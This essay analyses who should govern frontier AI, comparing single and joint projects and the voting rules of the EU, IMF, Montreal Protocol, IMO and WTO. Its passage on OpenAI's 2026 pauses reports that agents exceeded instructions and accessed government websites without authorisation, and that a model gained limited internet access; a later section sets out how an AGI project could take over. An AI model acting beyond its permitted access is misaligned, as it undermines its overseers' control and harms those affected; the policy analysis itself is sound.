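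Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model, so developers need to keep them secret. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two security reasons for having a single project. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could use the best protection the American government has. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could give thieves more ways in than several smaller companies would. Forethought can't tell whether merging the projects would make theft more or less likely overall, and thinks the government could protect several companies if it chose to.

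A party can vote on a release without holding a copy of the model's weights. It does need the test results, though, and these may describe dangerous abilities in detail. Sharing control therefore carries some security risk, but less than sharing the weights.

Hamilton wrote that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If five governments approve a harmful release, each can claim that it relied on the others' tests, an excuse that a single decider doesn't have. But knowing who decided helps only if somebody can act on it. In the German Marshall Fund's *Governance of One, Accountability for None* (2026), Josh Rudolph describes how Jensen Huang returned in November as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. President Trump dialled into the board meeting, told CNBC "I made the deal", and admitted that share prices were "probably"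 a motive. Rudolph objects that the decision overrode the concerns of the treasury secretary, the secretary of state and some intelligence officials.

It was clear who was responsible, but any consequences depended on Congress, which scheduled hearings, on investigative journalists, and on California's attorney general, who issued a subpoena. Hamilton's argument likewise assumed that voters could remove a bad president. If the head of an American AI company decides alone, a foreign hospital can easily identify who is responsible but can't remove that person.

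### Innovation, rivals and dictators

*People must remain in control of the future* (2026), by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that competition between independent developers drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Forethought expects one large central project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive. A committee that had to approve every experiment would probably reject the most unusual ones, including some that would have worked.

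This supports having several developers who are free to try things, but it doesn't show that each should set its own limits on danger. OpenAI's statement proposes shared limits, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before taking AI past each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check.

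The most influential argument in Washington concerns China. David Sacks, a former Trump official, warns that if American companies slow down, adversaries that don't share their qualms will catch up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei partly agrees. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. With a nine-month lead, for example, a six-month delay for safety work would leave democracies three months ahead, while a twelve-month delay would put them three months behind.

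So the lead limits how long anyone can wait. It does not settle who should decide how to use that time, although a slow joint procedure would take up some of it. Rudolph argues that a lead is worth having only if democracies use it to govern AI better than autocracies would. The rival may also become more careful. China's foreign ministry dismissed the call to slow down as "fearmongering", but Scott Singer thinks this position may change once Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer, 2026).

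Some people would accept shared control if they could choose whom to share it with. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat China's diplomacy at the United Nations as a threat to the American position. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a worldwide democratic body could itself become authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a joint AGI project. These figures are weak evidence about how a joint project would behave, because respondents were judging how to run their own country, and governments rather than the public would probably cast the project's votes.

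Even taken at face value, the survey is a reason to be careful about admitting members. Democracies could share control with one another and leave China out, and a member government could have a vote without a veto. Forethought goes further and argues that leaving countries out loses little. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation to all eight billion adds, by its reckoning, only about one more. That may be a fair measure of how many moral outlooks a project would include, but it is a poor measure of fairness to the billions outside, who would also live with the results.

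### OpenAI stops on its own

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its own work without delaying any other developer. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had published a report and said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards listed there.

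OpenAI then went further and paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. During the pause, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour.

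The best evidence from 2026 for sole control is that OpenAI stopped its most valuable work within days, without a treaty or a vote, despite being in an intense commercial race. It accepted what it calls a competitive cost. Simple models of a race predict that a company wouldn't do this. OpenAI was still being careful even though it also had selfish reasons to stop, since an agent that escapes its limits can harm its own developer and politicians were threatening tougher rules.

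The same events show how much depended on OpenAI's discretion. The company chose what would trigger the pause and what bar the model had to meet. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it decided for itself whether it was confident. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, company leaders may reject the internal safety group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework also permits OpenAI to adjust its requirements, which could mean relaxing them, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

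On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documents it thinks developers should need before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) describes full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI expects the practices to evolve. Rules this early probably should change as engineers learn more. But the company bound by these rules can also change them, and the outside assessors OpenAI let in that November have no vote on the changes.

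### Why joint restraint is harder

On 12 September, a week before OpenAI's second pause, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety work and outside oversight could catch up. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* (2026) reported. This time rivals agreed, and within nine hours Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, had written "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also backed the idea.

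Companies would find it much harder to agree on a pace of development than to agree with an essay. Anton Leicht, Singer's co-author at the Carnegie Endowment, says they would next need a standard, which could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into training, or how a company divides its resources between building new models and running existing ones. They would then need a way to check compliance. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement calling for tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, but Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent. Leicht also thinks the agreement would have to include practically everyone, because nearly as much risk would remain if even one major developer defected.

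Companies can carry out some of Amodei's plan without an agreement, such as admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. A common speed limit would require an agreement, and competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. Amodei therefore asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

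On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. As the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because company lawyers will now want to review any statement about a common pace. OpenAI's pause two days later raised no such problem, since OpenAI acted alone. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might protect talks about testing methods, but it seems less likely to protect an agreement to delay products.

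The suspicion behind antitrust law is reasonable here. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown could preserve its lead. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the call would look like an attempt to capture the regulators. OpenAI did stop training eight days later. But Sacks's test requires a company to show sincerity by losing ground to its rivals, which an agreement is supposed to prevent.

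Only a government could bind a company that refused to join, and in November 2026 the American government did not want to. In September Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His tone had softened by early November, when Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

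Congress had other proposals before it but had passed none of them into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three that would each let the federal government block dangerous models, which would reduce the companies' freedom to decide alone. The change would look smaller to people in Nairobi or Berlin, because the power to block would move from an American company to the American government.

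### Could the first AGI project become a government?

The arguments so far concern mistakes, in which one party may release something harmful or too many parties may delay something good. *AGI and World Government* raises a different worry. It argues in four steps that the first project to build AGI could gain power like a government's, even if nobody planned it.

1. The project controls its AI. Somebody has to decide which rules AGI follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve changes. This assumes that alignment works, meaning that developers can make an AI reliably pursue the goals they choose. Without that, the board controls nothing.
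2. AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. This "intelligence explosion" has to be fast and last a long time. A shortage of chips, or experiments that nobody can hurry, could stop it early.
3. The project's lead becomes overwhelming. Forethought imagines it automating more than 99% of the economy, building an army very rapidly and disarming other powers without bloodshed. For this to happen, the project must be able to make most of its progress without outside suppliers, and nobody else can have stopped it in time.
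4. The project then decides what happens to everyone else. It could give power back, for instance by publishing the model or handing the weights to political leaders, but that would be its own choice.

Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and Leicht reports that some researchers see the beginnings of AI that improves itself, which makes the second step more plausible. Forethought calls the third step speculative, and it looks less likely while several companies are close rivals. But a fast enough intelligence explosion could still turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

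The third step also depends on who runs the project, and Forethought concedes that a company's project is the least likely to end up ruling, because the company's government is far stronger at the start, can watch what it does, and can take it over by force. A state's own project has no such authority above it, though other countries could still threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips unless they got access to the weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to restrain this way, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer strong opponents outside. Forethought's own reasoning therefore implies that sharing control among governments makes the project more likely to become a world government.

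Forethought nevertheless prefers a coalition because it expects one to be less dangerous. If one member turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it. A company has weaker safeguards, since nobody designed corporate boards to govern political power. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it, and even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would in effect rule. Amodei, who has an interest in the opposite view, also names AI companies as a source of risk in an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Forethought adds that a government would probably seize a company on the verge of such power anyway, hastily and without involving its allies.

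That prediction weakens the concession. A company under a watchful democratic state may be the safest arrangement as long as the state restrains the company and something else restrains the state. If the state takes over the company, the restraint on the state becomes the important one. Trump's call to the Nvidia board shows how directly a president can already influence a technology company.

Countries outside the project that expect to live under somebody else's AI also have reason to act before it succeeds. They may steal the weights, cut corners on safety in their own projects or attack the project with weapons. Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders major benefits and believable assurances about their sovereignty. It would give coalition members fixed, weighted votes under a temporary agreement. Forethought holds these recommendations weakly, and they cover only the scenario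 in which the first project could take over, so they don't settle whether a joint project would be best overall.

### How many projects, and how many parties govern each?

"Centralise AGI development" can mean merging several projects into one or putting more parties in charge of a project, and either can be done without the other.

| | One party governs each project | Several parties govern each project |
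|---|---|---|
| One project | One government runs a national project | A coalition of governments runs a joint project |
| Several projects | Each company decides for itself | Companies compete, but need a shared body's approval for large training runs |

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* is mainly about the number of projects. Merging them into one would reduce the pressure on Western developers to race one another. It would also remove the competitors who have both the skill to notice a rival's misconduct and a motive to expose it. Someone inside a single project could more easily give its AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also have closer ties to the president than any one of several companies could.

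Forethought's best guess is that merging is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, though it stresses how uncertain it is. The guess relies on two judgements that others dispute. First, Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Readers who think the danger is much greater might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. Second, it assumes that governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between companies. There is some reason to doubt this, because in the autumn of 2026 four rival leaders publicly endorsed a slower pace and the government still declined to enforce one.

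Merging Western AI projects might not ease the race with China. Pooling Western computing power could widen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but China might respond by pooling its own. Rising training costs don't make a merger inevitable either. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each pay for their own training, split the revenue equally, and both make a profit.

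A joint project gives more parties a say but still concentrates power. If A to E merge their five projects and decide by simple majority, A can no longer release a model alone, which removes the unilateralist's curse among the five. But any three of them now control the only project, and a hospital or a small state that dislikes their terms has no other supplier. The members could promise to sell access widely and to stay out of politics. Forethought doubts that such promises would last, because a single project, unlike competing companies, would not need to sell access to survive and could change its policy.

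Some designs try to get the benefits of both. Forethought suggests a central project that does only the basic training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which adapt and sell them. It also suggests keeping the companies separate but making the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, which limits how far ahead it can get. Under the arrangement in the table's last cell, companies compete over products, but a central body decides when they may train significantly more capable AI. That body would own no models and so would have less power than a joint project, but its members would still need a rule for making decisions when they disagree.

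## How do international institutions decide without unanimity?

A treaty, or a change to one, normally binds only the governments that accept it. Rules that let most states bind the rest are exceptions, which governments must have agreed to in advance. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) surveyed 691 environmental treaties and found 491 procedures for amending them. In 54% of the procedures, any single member can block an amendment. In another 39%, a majority can adopt one, but other members can opt out. Only 30 procedures (6%) allow neither a veto nor an opt-out, and just 16 of these could bind a member that refuses its consent and stays in the treaty. Most of the 16 cover minor matters, and members have never used the few that cover serious ones.

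The European Union, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) each have a different rule for deciding without unanimity, and each rule protects particular parties.

### The EU counts states and people

In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws under a double majority. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, a law passes if at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. About 80% of EU laws pass this way. An abstention counts as a vote against. If a proposal comes from neither the European Commission (the EU's executive) nor the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72% (20 of 27).

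Counting states protects small countries, and counting people protects large ones. Any thirteen EU states can block a law. A smaller group can too if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy contain about 47% of the EU's people, but they can block a law only if a fourth state joins them. Even Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, would be enough. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), writing for the European Parliament's research service, explain the four-state condition as a limit on large states joining forces to stop proposals.

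Governments took decades to get used to outvoting each other. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, extended majority voting to more subjects from January 1966. France's president, Charles de Gaulle, objected to this and to the Commission's plans for farm spending, and France stayed away from Council meetings for seven months. The six member governments ended the dispute with the Luxembourg compromise. They agreed that when a majority vote would affect a country's "very important interests", ministers would try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that the talks had to continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the text records the disagreement without resolving it.

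The compromise did not change the treaty, so it gave no country a legal veto. Governments acted as if it did, and for more than fifteen years they seldom outvoted a country that invoked an important interest. In May 1982 Britain tried to use the compromise to stop a rise in farm prices, but most of the other governments voted the rise through.

Ministers still prefer to agree, and most laws that need only a qualified majority pass without any state voting against them. The voting rule affects these agreements too. Bélanger and Morin describe how members reach consensus while working out who would win a vote. A state that dislikes a draft law that twenty others support can ask for a small concession, perhaps two extra years to comply, but it can't hold out for a large one as it could under unanimity.

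States that fall short of a blocking minority also get some protection. If opponents reach 55% of the threshold for blocking a law, they can have the decision postponed while the Council looks for a compromise, as EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote* explains. Measured by population, that is about 19% of the EU (55% of 35%). The delay gives them more time to bargain, but the majority can still vote afterwards.

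The EU's record shows that states will accept majority votes on a great deal of ordinary law, but they do so under unusual conditions. They share a court that can enforce the result, and they vote so often that a country outvoted one month will probably need the winners' support the next, or have its own support to offer in exchange.

### Votes without power

The Council used a simpler system in 1958, when it had six members. West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes.

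On those proposals, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. The other five members all had an even number of votes, so any group of them had an even total. Luxembourg could have tipped the balance only by joining a group with exactly 11 votes, and no such group was possible. (Proposals from elsewhere also needed four states in favour. There Luxembourg could matter, as the fourth state alongside the three large ones.)

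The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures voting power in cases like this. It considers every combination of yes votes that would pass a proposal. A member voting yes is critical if the proposal would fail were that member to switch to no. A member's index is the number of times it is critical, divided by the total for all members.

Six states can form 64 combinations, 14 of which reach 12 votes. France is critical in 10 of those 14, Belgium in 6 and Luxembourg in none. The six members have 42 critical positions in total, so France's index is 10/42, or 23.8%. The last column repeats the calculation for a threshold of 13.

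| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Share of power if 12 votes pass | Share of power if 13 votes pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 11.1% |

If the founders had set the threshold at 13, Luxembourg would have had exactly as much power as Belgium, despite having half as many votes. The three large states would then have needed at least one small state's vote to pass anything. A small country negotiating over seats in a new institution could therefore gain much more from a slightly different threshold than from an extra vote, which might give it no additional power.

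The index treats every combination as equally likely, although some governments are natural allies and others hardly ever agree. It also leaves out everything a member can do besides vote. Luxembourg, for example, could argue its case in the Council and took its turn chairing it.

### The IMF gives more votes to those who pay more

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble. Each of its 191 members has votes that depend mainly on its quota, the sum it contributes, which broadly follows the size of its economy. This weighting protects the countries whose money is at risk. Other organisations have weighted votes differently. The satellite body Intelsat, for example, tied them to members' use of its network.

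The United States holds 16.49% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. Major policy decisions need 85% of the total vote. The other 190 members together hold 83.51%, so they cannot pass a major decision without the United States, although no article names it as having a veto. Most day-to-day decisions, including the approval of individual loan programmes, need only 50%, so the United States can be outvoted on them.

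Amendments to the IMF's founding articles used to need 80% of the votes. In the 1970s, as the American share was heading below 20%, members raised the threshold to 85%, partly to preserve the American veto. An amendment now needs acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the voting power, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The three-fifths requirement also gives small countries some protection, since 77 of the 191 members could block an amendment however few votes they had.

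To pass a major decision, the United States needs the support of members with another 68.51% of the votes. Other groups of members can also block a decision if they act together. The EU's members have about a quarter of the votes, which is enough, while Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14%, just too little to block one.

The veto has done the most harm by delaying changes to voting shares. IMF members agreed in 2010 on a reform that raised quotas and moved some voting power to emerging economies. It took effect only in 2016, in large part because the American president and Congress struggled for five years to agree on it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. A newer proposal to increase quotas would leave the American share, and therefore the veto, unchanged.

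China produces about a sixth of the world's output but has about 6% of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *China and the IFIs* (2026) contrasts the country's economic rise with its static voting power there. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* points out that redistribution is hard because the shares must add up to 100%, so one country can gain only if another loses. In October 2026 the IMF was exploring a new quota formula that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members (The Rio Times, *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform*, 2026).

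Changing the IMF's quotas requires 85% of the vote, so the United States can block any change that would remove its veto. This would be a serious flaw in AI governance, because AI changes faster than the world economy. If founders want voting weights to follow size or contribution, they could have the weights reset automatically every few years unless a large majority votes to stop the reset.

### The Montreal Protocol binds countries that vote no

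The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties can adjust the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, which in practice means tightening them. *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (Gehring, 2007) explains the procedure. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Under the article quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, unless the decision gives another date.

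Under the Montreal Protocol's original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority needed to adjust controls on ozone-depleting chemicals had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of them, so the countries that used the most could block any adjustment. *The London Amendment (1990)* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced this consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing and developed countries. This gave developing countries, which used little of the chemicals, a collective power to block adjustments.

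The separate count of developing countries became redundant as more of them joined. With 198 parties, 148 of them developing countries, which is close to the present membership, an adjustment needs 132 votes if everyone votes. Even if all 50 developed countries support it, it still needs votes from 82 developing countries, which is more than half of the 148. The separate count of developed countries still matters because 25 of them can block an adjustment that all the other 173 parties want, although no single country can.

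The London Amendment also gave developing countries reasons to accept being outvoted. It created a fund to pay the agreed extra costs of complying. Developing countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years. If a country could not comply because the money or technology failed to arrive, it could notify the other parties, who would then suspend the non-compliance procedure against it while they decided what to do. Staying outside was costly because members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members. In terms of Buchanan and Tullock's theory of voting rules, the outvoted countries received side payments even though the majority no longer needed their consent.

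Gehring found that by 2007 the parties had adopted every adjustment by consensus, without needing a vote, and that no other treaty seemed to have copied the procedure. Reluctant countries may have given way because they expected to lose a vote, or they may have agreed anyway, in which case the rule made little difference. Gehring's account of why governments accepted the rule partly supports the second explanation. When they accepted it, scientists knew the chemicals well and negotiators already expected to phase them out, so the political risk of being outvoted was small.

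The speed of the adjustment procedure is easier to credit. An adjustment binds all the parties at once, but covering a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In November 2004, the amendments of 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999 were in force for 175, 164, 121 and 84 of the 188 parties respectively.

### In shipping, silence means yes

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, oversees the safety rules for international shipping. Its founding convention gives each member one vote, according to the treaty texts collected in *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024). Its most important safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), covers matters such as fire protection and lifeboats.

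Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. Few governments opposed the amendments, but many never sent in an acceptance, and those adopted between 1966 and 1973 never came into force.

The 1974 version of the SOLAS convention changed the default for amendments to most technical rules from rejection to acceptance, a method called tacit acceptance. Two thirds of the SOLAS members present and voting in the IMO's safety committee must first adopt an amendment. Members then have a set period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment counts as accepted at the end of that period unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members whose combined merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It takes effect six months later for all members except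 those that objected.

With 168 members, roughly the present number, 57 governments would have to object to stop an amendment, whereas under the old rule the same number could stop one by doing nothing. The tonnage test protects the countries with the largest registered fleets, and it can give a few of them a great deal of power. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half the world's tonnage.

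Bélanger and Morin cite a count showing that, by 2021, SOLAS members had amended the 1974 convention 58 times and its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times. This is better evidence for a voting rule than most comparisons provide, because the rule changed while the organisation and the subject stayed the same. Their comparison across treaties is weaker. Treaties that let a majority adopt amendments and let dissenters stay outside them have averaged 2.75 amendments, against 0.87 for those that need everyone's consent. But the treaties in the first group are also larger, and many of their procedures cover technical annexes that members would expect to update often.

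The number of objections needed to stop an amendment varies a lot among the treaties with similar procedures that Gehring lists. A European wildlife treaty lets a third of its parties stop an amendment to an annex, while one on industrial accidents requires 16 states to object. Under the Baltic Sea convention, a single objection is enough, which amounts to a veto that a government must use openly and on time.

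Letting objectors opt out makes a majority vote easier to accept, but countries may end up with different obligations. When Bélanger and Morin wrote, members of the Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals, had added 20 substances to the original 12. India had accepted eight of the additions, China 11 and Australia none. In shipping, port inspections partly remedy this problem. A ship from a country that has objected to a rule still needs to enter foreign ports, where inspectors may hold it to local requirements, so its owner may gain little from the objection.

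### A trade ruling stands unless everyone rejects it

When one WTO member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel, usually of three experts, hears the case. Its ruling takes legal effect once the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, adopts it. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, adoption required consensus, so the losing country could block the ruling. Consensus was more a habit than a legal requirement. GATT's text gave each member one vote and let a majority of the votes cast decide most questions, as Schouten and colleagues document.

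Since 1995, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body has adopted a ruling unless there is a consensus against it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Previously, adopting a ruling required a consensus in favor. The losing country can now block a ruling only by persuading everyone else at the meeting, including the winner, to reject it. Members have never rejected a ruling this way. The rule protects the winner, which matters most when a small country has won against a large one.

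Reverse consensus also moves the real decision from the members to the people who write the ruling. To guard against their mistakes, the WTO created an Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom heard each appeal. Its reports also took effect unless every member rejected them. But the members appoint the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus, so one country can block every appointment.

American governments of both parties have complained that the WTO's Appellate Body exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines, and have blocked new appointments to it. Two of the three remaining members finished their terms in December 2019, which left too few to hear a case, and the last one left in November 2020. About 130 WTO members have repeatedly proposed filling the seats, but the American objection has been enough to stop them each time.

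A country that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to decide the case. The panel's ruling can't take effect while the appeal is pending, so the losing country can once again block it. The exception is disputes between WTO members that have agreed to use a substitute appeals procedure.

The rule for adopting rulings probably contributed to the fight over appointments. Because members had no practical way to reject a single ruling they thought badly wrong, a government that objected to the Appellate Body's decisions could much more easily act against the Body itself. A rule that made rulings easier to reject might have relieved some of that pressure. Since 2011, for example, certain fines that the European Commission recommends against eurozone countries for breaking budget rules take effect unless a qualified majority of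 governments rejects them. Governments can therefore stop a bad recommendation, though the country facing the fine can't do so alone.

The WTO could also have protected appointments to its Appellate Body by letting members stay until they were replaced, or by allowing a majority vote if governments failed to reach consensus within a few months. Because it did neither, a veto over appointments was as powerful as a veto over the Body's decisions.

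### How much of this carries over to AI?

None of these institutions governs anything much like frontier AI, and people looking for a precedent more often turn to nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Many of them propose or discuss a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and they agree on many of the comparison's weaknesses. Unlike uranium, AI is software that people can copy, and its development is led by companies rather than by states, which controlled nuclear technology at the start. AI also develops faster than institutions respond, and the world has not agreed on its dangers as it did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Incidents in 2026, after the review appeared, made some of these dangers less hypothetical, but governments still disagree about them.

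Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because it can show why a policy that worked for one would fail for the other. We can study voting rules the same way, by asking what made each one acceptable and whether AI has anything equivalent.

When states have believed that their security was at stake, the strongest have usually kept a veto. In the texts that Schouten and colleagues collected, an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, and an amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty needs the approval of all the original parties. An amendment to the United Nations Charter needs the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority and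 removed the veto over punishing violators. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one work in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

Bélanger and Morin find a similar but milder pattern among environmental treaties. Procedures that require everyone's consent are most common where there are few members and economic power is unequal. The typical treaty with such a procedure has 8 parties, compared with 30 or more where a majority can adopt amendments. They suggest that dominant states are reluctant to swap their bargaining power for a vote they could lose. A treaty on frontier AI would have to include two dominant states, the United States and China, and each would probably ask for a veto.

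Whether governments would accept being outvoted on an AI decision therefore depends largely on whether they regard it as a security matter. A rule about how developers report accidents, or which tests they run before a release, resembles a rule about lifeboats. Most governments have little to lose from being outvoted on it, and tacit acceptance would keep slow governments from delaying the rest. An order to halt a leading company's training run is closer to disarmament. A treaty could use the IMO's method for rules like those on reporting and testing without settling who may make decisions like halting a training run.

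Speed is a problem even for technical rules. The fastest ordinary amendment to SOLAS takes 18 months from the start of the objection period, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. The Montreal Protocol's six months would be better. An AI treaty could shorten the period further, but a small government with few experts would then have less chance to notice a harmful rule and object.

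Double majorities would also work differently in an AI treaty. A treaty that copied the Montreal rule might require separate majorities of the countries that host frontier developers and of all other countries. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, a majority of hosts would require both, giving each the veto that the rule was designed to avoid. Counting a few more countries as hosts would remove that veto. If the treaty instead applied the EU's 65% population test worldwide, China and India, with about 35% of the world's people, could come close to blocking anything with the help of two small allies. The United States, with about 4%, would have little influence and would be unlikely to accept the rule. IMF-style voting shares based on computing power would be just as unattractive to countries with few chips.

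The Montreal Protocol worked partly because its members knew which chemicals they would give up and expected substitutes to replace them, and because the fund covered much of the cost for poorer countries. Developers can't predict as confidently what a more capable model would do for medicine or an army, so governments have less idea what they might lose if they were outvoted. A fund or guaranteed access to models could still compensate countries for keeping to agreed limits, provided the limits were specific enough for someone to estimate the losses.

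All five institutions also depend on members being able to check what others do. Inspectors can board a ship, and customs officers can look for banned chemicals. For AI, advanced chips are the most promising thing to count. Baker, one author in Hatz's review, argues that checks on hardware could make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. Others reply that chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Released model weights have no close nuclear parallel. A ship that breaks the rules eventually needs a port, but someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own computers without any member state's permission.

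## What happens when a powerful party loses the vote?

A state that loses a vote can refuse to carry out the decision, opt out if the rules allow it, or leave. This is the main weakness of deciding without everyone's consent. The other members can rarely force a state to obey, and a powerful state can often hurt them more than they can hurt it.

A dissatisfied member of a group can complain or propose changes, or it can leave. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) named these two of the basic responses "voice" and "exit". They affect each other, since a state that would do well outside the group can win concessions by hinting that it might leave, even if the rules give it no veto.

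*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning it must be in each member's interest to join and to keep its promises, given how the others will react if it doesn't.

### When does it pay to leave?

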